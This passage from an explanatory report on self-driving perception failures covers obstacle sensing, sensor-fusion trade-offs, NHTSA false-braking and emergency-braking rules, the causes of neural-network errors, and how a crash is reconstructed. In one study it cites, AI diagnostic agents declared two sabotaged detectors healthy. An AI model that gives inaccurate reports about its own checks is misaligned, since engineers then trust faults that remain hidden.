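A monitor may correctly report that the input is unusual or the sensor impaired, and the planner may still not know whether the output is wrong. The three can occur in almost any combination:

| Situation | Unusual input? | Impaired sensor? | Wrong output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant labelled "cow" | Yes | No | Wrong label, right place |
| Ordinary truck discarded with a score of 0.35 | No | No | Yes |
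| Bus with a new and strange paint scheme, correctly detected | Yes | No | No |
| Thin fog over an empty road | No | Yes | No |
| Dust hiding the vehicle ahead | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

An impairment check offered no protection in the Ford crash in Philadelphia, because the camera was working normally when its software missed the stopped Hyundai. Measuring how unusual an image is can also fail to reveal an error. A monitor based on feature distance might not have raised an alert in some of Richards' tests of CLIP, where the hazard decision changed although the features changed only slightly.

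Consistency checks come closer to testing the output itself. In Tempe, software that counted the label changes could have raised an alarm without determining which label was right or whether a person pushing a bicycle was unusual. Similarly, if a vehicle disappears from the object list while it should still be in the lane, that is good evidence of an error. Such a check might have helped in the Tesla crashes where FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead, but not in those where it never detected one, because the vehicle would never have been on the list.

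## Can a vehicle avoid an obstacle it cannot name?

A truck missing from the perception system's object list still reflects laser pulses and radio waves and hides the road behind it. Software can use this evidence to infer that something solid is in the way without identifying it. To avoid a mattress, for example, the car only has to detect that something 30 cm high is lying in its lane.

A vehicle can often avoid an obstacle it cannot name, but every method of doing so misses some obstacles, and a vehicle that brakes for everything its sensors detect will brake far too often.

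### Measuring instead of recognising

The most direct method uses lidar. The software estimates the road surface, removes the points that lie on it, and groups the remaining points into clusters. A cluster that rises well above the surface in the car's lane is probably an obstacle, whether it is a sofa or a cow. The method gets weaker with distance because the beams spread apart. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, the gap between them at 100 metres is

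100 × tan(0.2°) ≈ 0.35 metres,

so a tyre fragment 15 cm high can fall between two beams. Even when a beam hits it, a small error in the estimated road surface can make it look like part of the road. Very dark or mirror-like surfaces may return too little light to the sensor, while steam and smoke can return enough to look solid.

Two cameras side by side (a stereo pair) can also measure distance, because an object appears in a slightly different place in each image:

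shift in pixels = focal length in pixels × gap between the cameras ÷ distance

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 30 cm between the cameras, an object shifts between the two images by 10 pixels at 30 metres and 3 pixels at 100 metres. An error of a quarter of a pixel changes the estimated distance by less than a metre at 30 metres, but by about 8 metres at 100. The software also has to match the same detail in both images, which is hard on a blank surface such as the side of a trailer and in darkness or glare.

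A single camera can use motion to estimate the time to impact. An object on a collision course grows in the image, and its width in the image divided by its rate of growth gives the time to impact, whatever its real size. With the same focal length, an object 2 metres wide at 100 metres spans 20 pixels. If the car approaches at 30 metres per second, the image grows by 6 pixels per second, so impact is about 3.3 seconds away. At ten frames per second, the width grows by only 0.6 pixels per frame. Objects beside the road move across the image much faster, so the motion cue is weakest for objects in the car's own path.

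High-resolution radar, or imaging radar, uses more antennas to narrow the beam and to measure height as well as direction. A beam 1 degree wide spreads to about 2.6 metres at 150 metres, half the width of the beam in the earlier example. The narrower beam and the height measurement make it easier to tell a stopped truck from a sign beside the lane or a bridge above it. Foam, dry wood and plastic still return weak echoes, and reflections from barriers and tunnel walls can cause the radar to detect objects that do not exist.

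### Occupancy networks

An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates which are filled, often from camera images alone. Developers can build the training targets from lidar points collected over many frames. A mattress then counts as filled space even if no annotator has named it, whereas a box detector trained on the same frames would learn to treat it as background.

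The grid's range and cell size limit what the network can represent. *Diffusion-Based Generative Models for 3D Occupancy Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) evaluates a model on Occ3D-nuScenes, a benchmark with 17 categories and a grid that extends 40 metres in each direction in cells 0.4 metres across. A car that first detects an obstacle at 40 metres must be travelling at no more than about 24 metres per second (85 km/h) to stop in time, even if it brakes at once at 7 metres per second squared. A plank 10 cm thick takes up a quarter of a cell's height. Commercial networks may well reach further and use finer cells.

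An occupancy network also learns from examples what filled space looks like, so it can mark space as empty when the space holds an object unlike any in its training data. This is a particular risk with cameras, because the network infers depth instead of measuring it. *LOC* (2025) reports that most earlier work assumed a fixed set of categories, and uses models trained on images and text to extend that set.

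Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, report that standard occupancy networks tend to assign unfamiliar objects to familiar categories. They used an image generator to add 26 kinds of unusual object to two sets of street scenes, and built a third set from real lidar recordings. Their system gives each cell an anomaly score. They measured how often a randomly chosen anomalous cell scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, which would be 50% for guessing. The system reached about 65% on one synthetic set and on the real one, but 48%, no better than chance, on the other synthetic set.

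These figures measure whether the system recognised an object as unfamiliar. If it marks a sofa as filled space but labels it "car", that counts against it, although a vehicle using the system would still brake for the sofa. Existing methods also place objects inaccurately, so Zhang and colleagues used a second measure that tolerates errors of up to 1.2 metres. An error of that size, about a third of a lane's width, is enough to make an obstacle at the edge of the vehicle's path appear outside it.

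Even with a perfect map of occupied space, the planner cannot decide whether to brake from the map alone, because a plastic bag and a concrete block can fill the same cells. It also needs to estimate how solid an object is and how it will move. Waymo's software misjudged how solid the pole in Phoenix was, and Uber's software failed to predict correctly how the pedestrian in Tempe would move.

### Should one sensor be enough to trigger braking?

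Suppose that a camera misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and a radar misses 1 in 100. If either sensor may trigger braking, the car misses an obstacle only when both do. If their misses are independent, this happens in

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or 1 case in 100,000. If both must agree, the car misses whatever either sensor misses:

1 − (0.999 × 0.99) ≈ 1.1%.

The pair is then slightly worse than the radar alone, and eleven times worse than the camera alone.

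Assuming independence is optimistic, because small, distant objects are hard for both sensors to detect. Suppose the radar misses half of the obstacles that the camera misses, while its overall miss rate stays at 1 in 100. The either-sensor rule then misses 0.001 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000, which is fifty times the rate under independence. The agreement rule's miss rate barely changes.

False alarms move the other way. Suppose that in one-second scenes with no obstacle, the camera reports one falsely in 1 scene out of 10,000 and the radar in 1 out of 1,000, again independently:

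| Rule | Missed obstacles, independent | Missed obstacles, overlapping misses | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor triggers braking | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | About 15 minutes |
| Both must agree | 1.1% | 1.05% | About 2,800 hours |

If an obstacle requires emergency braking once every 1,000 hours, the either-sensor rule produces nearly 4,000 false alarms for each real obstacle. The agreement rule produces about one false alarm for every three real obstacles, and misses 1 obstacle in 91. Both sensors can also raise a false alarm at the same time, for instance at a bridge that reflects radar and casts a dark shadow, so the agreement rule would probably perform worse than this in practice.

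This is why a designer may knowingly accept missed detections. No driver would tolerate emergency braking every quarter of an hour, and in a Level 2 car the driver is there to catch the 1 in 91 that the system misses. Tesla's emergency braking in the Delray Beach car required the radar and camera to agree. A robotaxi developer has much more reason to pay for better sensors than to rely on agreement between poor ones. A compromise between the two rules is to slow gently when one sensor detects an obstacle and brake hard only once another confirms it.

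### How harmful is false braking?

NHTSA opened investigation PE22-002 in February 2022, after 354 complaints about 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). Drivers said the cars slowed suddenly with nothing ahead while cruise control or Autopilot was on. The complaints did not concern emergency braking.

The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. By then the investigation covered 695,000 cars and 25,900 reported incidents, most of them from Tesla's records. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes cars typically losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions and considered the demonstrated hazard low, but said that closing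 the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

This record suggests that brief false braking, with a driver ready to override it, rarely causes a crash. But "rarely" may not be enough. If the reports were independent and no crash went unrecorded, zero crashes in 25,900 incidents would still be compatible with a rate of up to about

3 ÷ 25,900 ≈ 1 in 8,600

at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the 4,000 false alarms in the example above could cause a crash for every two real obstacles. Harder braking would presumably be more dangerous. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* describes a separate investigation, still active, of Freightliner trucks that braked for obstacles that were not there. In some of the 18 complaints, the truck came to a complete stop in its lane.

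Complaints are also a poor measure of how often false braking happens. NHTSA noted that complaints about Teslas rose around public events, including the opening of its investigation. In early 2022, Tesla released two software updates to reduce false braking, and incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before the case closed. The updates probably helped, but some owners may have stopped reporting. A developer can also reduce false braking by accepting more missed detections, which a count of false-braking incidents does not include.

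### What the US emergency-braking standard tests

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA adopted in May 2024, sets limits on both kinds of error. It requires emergency braking to operate up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent. The tests for stopped vehicles end at lower speeds, as set out in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*:

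| Test | Speed | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle, driver does not brake | 10 to 80 km/h (6 to 50 mph) | No contact |
| Stopped vehicle, driver brakes about 1 second after the warning | 70 to 100 km/h (43 to 62 mph) | No contact |
| False activation | Set by a separate procedure | Less than 0.25 g of added automatic braking |

There are two false-activation tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, which radar could easily mistake for an obstacle because it is metal, even though it is flat. In the other, the car passes between two vehicles that stand outside its path, according to 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*. A typical Tesla complaint describes losing, say, 15 mph in two seconds, which is about 0.34 g and would fail either test. But the tests are a poor measure of how often a car brakes falsely on the road, because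 a system that brakes for one steel plate in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of passing a single run.

The test conditions also remove much of what makes detection hard. Tests with a vehicle ahead take place in daylight, with no fog, rain or low sun in front of or behind the car. The road has no bridges overhead, and no stationary objects within 7.4 metres of the path unless the test calls for them. The vehicle ahead faces the same way as the car, so the tests don't reproduce crossing trailers like those at Williston and Delray Beach. The standard defines emergency braking as detecting "vehicles, objects, and road users", but its collision tests use only dummy vehicles and pedestrians, so a car that can't detect a mattress could still pass them all.

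Car makers asked NHTSA to relax the no-contact rule. The agency's November 2024 amendments, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, clarified the warning signals and corrected a pedestrian test. NHTSA refused to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, or to pass a car that succeeded in, for example, only five of seven runs.

The second refusal matters for a system whose output varies from run to run. A car that avoids the target 99% of the time has an 18% chance of hitting it at least once in 20 runs. A manufacturer can reduce that chance by making the car brake on weaker evidence, but this may cause more false braking on the road. The industry's main association said the rule would endlessly frustrate drivers and challenged it in court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025, according to National Law Review's *The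 Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

NHTSA argued in 2024 that one car it had tested could meet the requirements, and that this car cost less than average. It also pointed to an insurance institute's tests in which cars approached a stopped vehicle at 70 km/h. The share of cars that avoided the target in every run rose from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024.

Two years later, on 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the one for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The agency also asked for data on false braking. Despite the headline, the 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule. Perez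 (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd that the same department is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars that depend on automatic braking.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar?

Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo and Zoox combine them with radar and lidar. The best argument for cameras alone is that every added sensor brings more false alarms, and if the software filters these out by requiring the sensors to agree, it also misses more real obstacles. A radar that cannot tell a stopped truck from a bridge is least useful where the camera most needs backup. This supports Elon Musk's claim that ordinary radar made Tesla's combined radar and camera results worse. Cameras are also cheap, so a manufacturer can fit them to every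 car and collect more training data.

For a mixed set of sensors, the best argument is that different physical conditions impair them. In general terms:

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun ahead | Can lose contrast or saturate | Some added noise | Almost unaffected |
| Darkness | Depends on headlights and other lamps | Works with its own light | Unaffected |
| Dense fog | Loses range and contrast | Loses range, and fog can look solid | Little affected |

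If fog stops the camera from seeing an object but leaves the radar working, their misses overlap less, and the chance that both miss the object comes closer to the 1 in 100,000 expected if their misses were independent. Radar and lidar also measure distance directly, so they can register an object that no network has learned to recognise. This advantage shrinks if all the measurements go into one network trained with the same list of labels, because that network can learn to treat a real echo as background.

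PE22-002 offers some evidence for each side. NHTSA wrote that Tesla's complaint and field data showed "some behavior that aligned" with the switch to cameras alone. This suggests that removing the radar may have increased false braking at first, the opposite of what Musk's argument implies. But complaints then fell almost to nothing. To the extent that complaints reflect false braking, this suggests that a camera system can keep it low. NHTSA is still investigating, in EA26002, whether Tesla's cameras miss too much in glare, fog and dust.

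Extra sensors have not prevented similar failures elsewhere. The two Fords that hit stopped cars at night carried radar, and the Zoox robotaxi that drove into smoke had both radar and lidar. NHTSA's summary of its tests on 2025 models does not separate cars with radar from cars without it, so the trouble in low light cannot be attributed to either design.

These cases are weak evidence about the sensors themselves because they differ in software, roads and the role of the driver. A fairer test would be to drive one car through the same glare, darkness and fog with its radar and lidar on and then off, retune the software for each set of sensors, and count both missed obstacles and false braking. Until someone publishes such figures for a commercial system, the case for mixed sensors in a driverless car rests on physics, and it holds only if one good sensor can slow the car without waiting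 for the others to agree.

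## Why is there no single faulty line of code?

An engineer can usually fix ordinary software by finding the wrong instruction and correcting it, but a trained network can miss a truck even when every instruction in the program is correct. The miss comes from the combined effect of millions of weights, and any of several changes to the data, the training or the settings could have prevented it.

### The same miss with and without a bug

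Suppose a detector gives an image region raw scores of 5 for truck, 2 for background and 1 for car. Softmax turns these into a 94% share for truck. Now suppose the program that copies the network onto the car's computer mistakenly adds 6 to every background score. The background score rises to 8, the truck's share falls to 5%, and the car misses the truck.

A detector can have a bug in the usual sense, where one stored number is wrong and correcting it fixes the fault. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted such a bug in a Faster R-CNN detector by adding 6 to the constant used in the background label's score. They gave the weights to three AI agents without telling them whether anything was wrong. In a network trained in the ordinary way, the constants for all the labels should sum to about zero. Two agents noticed that they summed to 6.03, with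 the whole excess in the background entry. All three agents restored the detector's original performance.

A second detector has exactly the weights that training produced, but its scores for the same region are 2 for truck, 5 for background and 1 for car. The truck's share is again 5%. The code multiplies and adds correctly, and no weight has an earlier, correct value to restore. ResNet-50, an image network on which many detectors are built, has about 25 million weights, and any number of them may have contributed to the low score.

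### No complete specification of a truck

A bug is a departure from a specification, which is a statement of what the software should do. An engineer can completely specify what it means to sort a list of numbers, but not how to recognise a truck from pixels. The definition "a motor vehicle built to carry goods" describes a truck's purpose, not its appearance in an image. Rules about wheels, cabs and cargo boxes have exceptions, such as a trailer whose cab is outside the picture. This is why engineers train a network to recognise trucks.

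The labelled examples replace this rule, but they specify the desired output only for the frames in the training set.

Engineers can still write partial specifications, such as a requirement that the system detect 99.9% of trucks in the car's lane at 100 metres in daylight. A test can show that a network falls short of this, but the requirement doesn't determine what any particular weight should be. It also allows one miss in a thousand, so a network could meet it and still miss the truck in a fatal crash.

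The crash would still be a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference, includes among failures cases where a system meets its specification but the specification does not adequately describe what the system is for. It calls this gap a specification fault and notes that people may recognise it only from its consequences.

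### The chain from fault to failure

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which people tend to mix up in everyday language. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. One component's failure acts as a fault for any component that depends on it, where it can cause another error and another failure.

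For the truck with a score of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.5, the chain runs as follows:

1. The low score is an error inside the perception system.
2. The threshold removes the truck, and the perception system fails by delivering an incomplete object list.
3. The incomplete list is a fault from the planner's point of view. It leads to an error, a planned path through the truck.
4. The car follows the path and hits the truck, which is the failure of the whole vehicle.

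When the detector gives a truck a low score, any later step can still prevent a crash. The tracker may keep the truck on its list of objects, or the driver may brake. The same low score does no harm if the truck is standing in a car park.

A fault can lie dormant until a particular input activates it. For the low score, that input may have been a trailer seen from the side at a certain distance. In large conventional programs, according to Avižienis and colleagues, most remaining faults are hard to reproduce because they depend on complex combinations of conditions. A network's error is often easier to reproduce, since the same weights and sensor data give nearly the same score every time, but it is hard to decide which of the error's causes to call the fault.

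### Six candidates for the fault

**A weight.** In a detector that scores each label separately, a score of 0.35 corresponds to a raw score of

ln(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ≈ −0.62,

and a score of 0.5 corresponds to zero. The raw score therefore has to rise by 0.62. Suppose the last layer multiplies 256 features by 256 weights and adds up the results. If one feature has a value of 2, raising its weight by 0.31 is enough. If the features average 0.5, raising all 256 weights by 0.005 also works. Changes in earlier layers could do the same. Almost any weight could therefore be "the" faulty one, and each change would also alter the scores of other objects, perhaps turning some bridges into trucks.

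The network might have scored the truck higher if its training data had contained more trailers seen from the side. But one extra picture would probably have made little difference, so the fault would have to be the absence of several hundred pictures, none of which was essential on its own.

**A wrong label.** Annotators may have left some crossing trailers without a box, which trains the network to treat them as background. If they were told to mark every truck, each missing box is a definite mistake that someone can correct. One missed box among tens of thousands of frames would rarely change what the network detects, but the same mistake in hundreds of frames might.

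A training objective that uses a simple loss penalises missing a truck in the self-driving car's lane no more than missing a car in a driveway. If a developer made the penalty for missing the truck ten times larger, the trained model would probably give vehicles ahead higher scores but also produce more false alarms.

**The threshold** comes closest to being a faulty line, because it can be a single number in a settings file. With a threshold of 0.3, the software would have kept its detection of the truck. But someone deliberately chose 0.5 to limit false braking, and that setting may have prevented other crashes.

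The Tesla at Delray Beach was using Autopilot on a road with cross traffic, which Tesla had not designed the system for. If the software had been unable to switch on there, the driver would have been steering, regardless of how the network classified the trailer.

Pavlitska and colleagues divide the limitations of networks into two groups. The first come from data, training and labelling, and developers can often fix them. The second come from how networks work and are harder to remove. The missing pictures and wrong labels belong to the first group. A network's reliance on cues that merely accompany trucks may belong to both, since better data can weaken it without giving the network any understanding of why those cues appear with trucks.

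### Several causes of one crash

A common test counts something as a cause if the crash would not have happened without it. All six candidates can pass this test for the same crash. Avižienis and colleagues write that later examination often traces a system failure to several coexisting faults, so this is not limited to neural networks. In a network, though, the number of changes that would have prevented the crash is practically unlimited, as the arithmetic for the weights shows.

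Testing one change at a time can also miss a real contributor to a crash. The Ford in Philadelphia had a cruise control rule that kept it from slowing for stationary vehicles at high speed. Removing this rule alone would have achieved almost nothing, because the car did not detect the stopped Hyundai until just before impact. But if the camera had worked better, the rule would still have blocked one form of braking.

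Which cause to name depends on whether the aim is to repair the system or to assign blame. A repair should target whatever change would prevent the most crashes of the same kind without adding much false braking, while blame falls on the decision that a competent developer should have made differently. These can differ, since lowering the threshold may be the quickest repair even if the worst decision was to allow the system on that road.

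### Fifty networks that differed only in their random seed

Two networks trained with the same data, objective and code can treat an unusual truck differently. Training starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order. A number called the random seed controls both, and a different seed produces different final weights.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data. They trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a much larger pretrained network, 30 times with different seeds and starting values for that stage. They tested all the networks on degraded photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar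 objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 networks) | BiT (30 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Strong motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
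| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 smaller networks scored almost the same on ordinary images, but the spread in their scores was about twenty times as large on pixelated images. A network two standard deviations above the average would label about 24.5% of the pixelated images correctly, compared with about 15% for a network two standard deviations below it. Scores on ordinary images did little to predict which networks would do better on the degraded images.

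Networks with similar averages can also make different mistakes. Two of the smaller networks gave different labels to 16% of ordinary images on average, and to 51% of ObjectNet images. Disagreement was lower for BiT, the larger network, at 6% and 25%.

The seed explains only a small part of the accuracy lost on unusual images. Pixelation lowered the smaller networks' accuracy by 56 percentage points on average, while the differences between seeds were a few points. These networks were also classifiers from 2020 tested on heavily degraded photographs, not detectors tested on traffic. However, D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a medical network for retina photographs. Ten versions of it varied more in performance on images from a camera type missing from the training data. A car maker could create the same situation by changing its camera supplier.

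The result means that the truck that scored 0.35 might have scored 0.6 if training had started from a different seed. The seed would then count as a cause of the crash by the same test as the threshold. Yet nobody made a mistake in choosing the seed, and a different one might produce a network that detects this truck but misses another. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers must test directly for any behaviour they need that the ordinary test score does not guarantee.

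### How far can researchers trace a failure inside a network?

If researchers could read a network's internal activity, they might find the part responsible for a miss. This is hard partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network meant to help with this. It re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a longer list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as a car ahead.

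*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) applied this method to two end-to-end driving models. One of them, GTRS, scores possible paths separately for collisions, traffic lights, progress and other criteria. In GTRS, several features responded to a car ahead, depending on its distance, type and colour. One of these also affected the traffic-light score, probably because a car close in front often means a junction. This association is usually right, which is why training produced it, but it could mislead the model when a car has stopped for some other reason.

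They then switched off three features that seemed harmful. The overall driving score on a benchmark rose from 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.52 for the original model without the autoencoder. The collision score improved, but the progress score fell from 0.64 to 0.54, so the model drove more cautiously. This is good evidence that the features affect driving, but weaker evidence that the researchers found a specific defect, because the change applied to every scene. They consider it "generally not feasible" to assign a clear meaning to every feature.

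Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, studied a planner with one camera. Groups of its features matched the intended route (left, right or straight on) with 98.3% accuracy. The intended route is one of the planner's inputs, which makes this result less impressive. The camera image, alone or combined with other inputs, accounted for about a third of the variation in the features. But strengthening or weakening single features changed the planned path and the braking in predictable ways, so the features were more than a by-product.

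*X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces an individual misclassification of a medical image to the layers that most influenced it, then calculates a change to the weights that corrects the error while preserving the network's other results. Finding a layer where a correction works helps with repair, but it does not show that the error began there.

The faults planted by Li and colleagues give a rough idea of how well such methods might find the origin of a missed truck, because the researchers knew what each fault was. Across several kinds of vision model, their agents repaired 123 of 162 faulty networks and left all 21 healthy ones alone. On the object detector, they repaired only 7 of 15. They corrected every fault in how the detector's final outputs were arranged or scaled, but none of the three in which the researchers had flipped filters deep inside the network. In two of those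 three cases, the agents declared the detector healthy although it had lost 5 points of average precision in one and 9 in the other.

Li and colleagues attribute these misses to the lack of a reliable record of the detector's normal internal activity. The agents did much better on networks that stored such a record, because they could look for the first layer that departed from it. A learned weakness is probably even harder to locate. The network that misses a crossing trailer is the original, so there is no earlier, normal version to compare it with. If training never produced a feature for trailers seen from the side, researchers also have no such feature to find.

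### Hand-written rules and end-to-end systems

Some failures do trace to one of the many rules that people wrote into driving software. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history whenever her label changed. Uber later changed that rule, but it was not a bug in the narrow sense, because the code did what its designers intended. Avižienis and colleagues classify decisions like this as deliberate faults without malice. Such faults usually result from trade-offs, and people often recognise them as faults only after a failure.

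The code around a network can also contain ordinary bugs. A program may pass an image's colour channels to the network in the wrong order, or swap the width and height of a box that the network outputs. Engineers should rule out these bugs first, because they can look like poor learning and have exact fixes.

End-to-end systems contain fewer hand-written rules between the cameras and the planned path. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that these systems also lack the clear interfaces where engineers used to test each module. To find the source of a failure, engineers then tend to change the data and retrain repeatedly, guided mainly by guesswork. A missed truck becomes an error inside the network instead of the failure of one component.

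There may be no confidence threshold to blame either. The fault could still lie in the training data, the objective or the choice of permitted roads, and the objective matters more because it now has to balance safety against progress. Developers can design models to be somewhat easier to analyse. GTRS, which produces separate scores, was easier to analyse than the other model, which concentrates on one overall score. But the GTRS traffic-light score is highest when the scene has no traffic light, so a high score means only that the model found no sign of a violation.

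### Is anyone responsible?

People may have done something wrong even if no line of code is faulty, because they made most of the choices on the list of candidates. Someone decided which recordings to label, which tests the network had to pass, where to set the threshold and on which roads drivers could use the system. Avižienis and colleagues include omissions among human-made faults, so a decision not to test with crossing trailers would count. Without needing to find a faulty line of code, the NTSB criticised Uber's risk assessment after the Tempe crash and, after the Delray Beach crash, Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot.

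Many people contribute to a perception failure, and most of them bear little responsibility for it. An annotator who missed one box hardly caused a death, and nobody can be blamed for a random seed. But identifiable people at the company decide how to test the system and whether to release it, and they are responsible for those decisions. If the company knows that its training procedure can produce networks with different weaknesses, it has reason to test the particular network it installs under the conditions that matter, and not just check the average score.

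Some crashes may be no one's fault, because even after a careful developer has tested widely, the car can meet a truck that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Distinguishing these crashes from negligent ones takes judgement. Avižienis and colleagues expect that a board of inquiry or a court will often have to decide whether there was professional malpractice, and they add that a whole organisation can lack the competence for a job. Such inquiries depend on records of who set the threshold, what miss rate they accepted and which tests they left out.

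## How is a single perception failure reconstructed?

An investigator who wants to know why a car missed a truck has to work out what was on the road, what each stage of the software produced, and what would have changed the result. A sensible order is:

1. Secure the logs and video.
2. Align their clocks.
3. Establish what was physically visible.
4. Find the first stage whose output departs from the scene.
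5. Re-simulate the failure with the original software.
6. Change one factor at a time.
7. Search for similar cases.
8. State how confident each conclusion is.

Suppose a truck has broken down at dusk and stands in the lane at a 30-degree angle. A car with driver assistance approaches at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), brakes late and hits the truck at about 17 metres per second. The car's software discards camera detections that score below 0.5, and a radar echo from a stationary object can trigger braking only if a camera detection matches it. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the developer has a complete recording, which outside investigators rarely get.

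### Securing the logs and aligning the clocks

The developer first copies the sensor data, the output of each software stage, the settings and the exact software version, which a wireless update could otherwise replace. The developer also needs the calibration records, because a misaligned camera makes objects appear in the wrong place. The NTSB reported that Uber had last calibrated its sensors five days before the Tempe crash.

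Some recordings fail, as one did in the Ford that crashed in San Antonio. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but police photographs showed its hazard lights flashing after the crash. The NTSB could not determine why the recording failed.

A car's modules can keep separate clocks. If the camera's clock runs 0.3 seconds ahead of the brake controller's, the truck's position is off by 7.5 metres at 25 metres per second. An investigator can line the clocks up on an event that both modules recorded, such as the jolt of the impact. A module that saves data five times a second still leaves an uncertainty of up to 0.2 seconds, or 5 metres.

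Known distances provide another check. Two seconds before the impact in Philadelphia, the Ford was about 64 metres from the stopped Hyundai Elantra. The Ford's log recorded a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead, so that vehicle, probably the swerving Hyundai Genesis, had already passed the Elantra. The log also recorded a time to collision of 7.3 seconds, which makes the closing speed 71 ÷ 7.3 ≈ 9.7 metres per second and the Genesis's speed about 49 mph.

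Investigators also have to know which log entries are measurements. Even when the Ford's log showed no vehicle ahead, it contained the entry "moving", because the software fills in that field by default. The confidence value was 0 for both the Genesis and the Elantra, so a 0 doesn't necessarily mean the software had low confidence that something was there.

### What could the sensors have picked up?

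A missed detection is weak evidence of a perception failure if a bend or another vehicle hid the object. For the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB calculated from the road's curve and crest that the Elantra would have been visible from at least 160 metres away if no traffic blocked the view.

The Ford's saved images measured only 120 by 160 pixels. If the long side covers 90 degrees, a car 1.8 metres wide at 64 metres spans about 2 pixels. Such a coarse image can show that a car was there at close range, but not how clearly the car appeared in the network's input, which presumably had a much higher resolution.

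In the invented case, the full-resolution video shows the truck in plain view from 150 metres, though with little contrast, and the radar picks up an echo from 120 metres.

### The first wrong output

The developer now compares the scene with the output of each stage:

| Distance to truck | Radar | Camera network's score | Object list | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m | Stationary echo | 0.12 | Empty | Keeps speed |
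| 80 m | Stationary echo | 0.35 | Empty | Keeps speed |
| 60 m | Stationary echo | 0.41 | Empty | Keeps speed |
| 30 m | Stationary echo | 0.52 | Truck | Waits for confirmation |
| 25 m | Stationary echo | 0.60 | Truck | Brakes fully |

The car needs about 45 metres to stop and travels another 5 while the tracker confirms the object, so the truck had to be on the list by the time it was 50 metres away. The reconstruction therefore has to explain the row for 60 metres.

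At 60 metres, the network put a box in the right place, but its confidence score was below the threshold, so the system discarded it. If the same network usually gives stopped trucks a score of about 0.85 at that distance, this score was unusually low, and the problem started inside the network, before the threshold was applied. The developer can see this only by comparing the crash with ordinary recordings.

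The NTSB made a similar comparison for the Tempe crash, working from outside the company. Uber supplied a summary of its data and played back the sensor recordings, and investigators used the output to build a timeline of the system's labels and predicted paths.

### Running the crash again

The first re-simulation should repeat the original run without changes. If the original software again scores the truck at 0.41 at 60 metres, the developer can trust the set-up. If it scores the truck at 0.70, the set-up differs from the run in the car, perhaps because of dropped frames or a different processor, and further tests are of little use until the developer finds the difference.

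A replayed recording does not change in response to the software's actions. If altered software brakes 60 metres from the truck, the next recorded frame comes from a position that the slowing car would not yet have reached. The recording can therefore show whether the software detects the truck by that distance, but determining whether the car would stop requires a calculation or a simulator that generates new sensor data.

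The developer then changes one factor at a time:

| Change | If the car now responds in time | If it still responds too late |
|---|---|---|
| Relight the scene as midday | Dusk contributed to this miss, or the editing itself raised the score | Light alone does not explain the miss, but it may matter in combination |
| Turn the truck to face along the lane | The angle contributed; why the network handles it badly is still open | Something else about the truck or the scene kept the score low |
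| Lower the threshold to 0.4 | The network had a usable candidate; 0.4 may still be a bad setting overall | The candidate was too weak or too late, or a later stage removed it |
| Let radar trigger braking alone | The radar data were good enough here; the rule may be unsafe elsewhere | The echo was misplaced, or a filter had already removed it |

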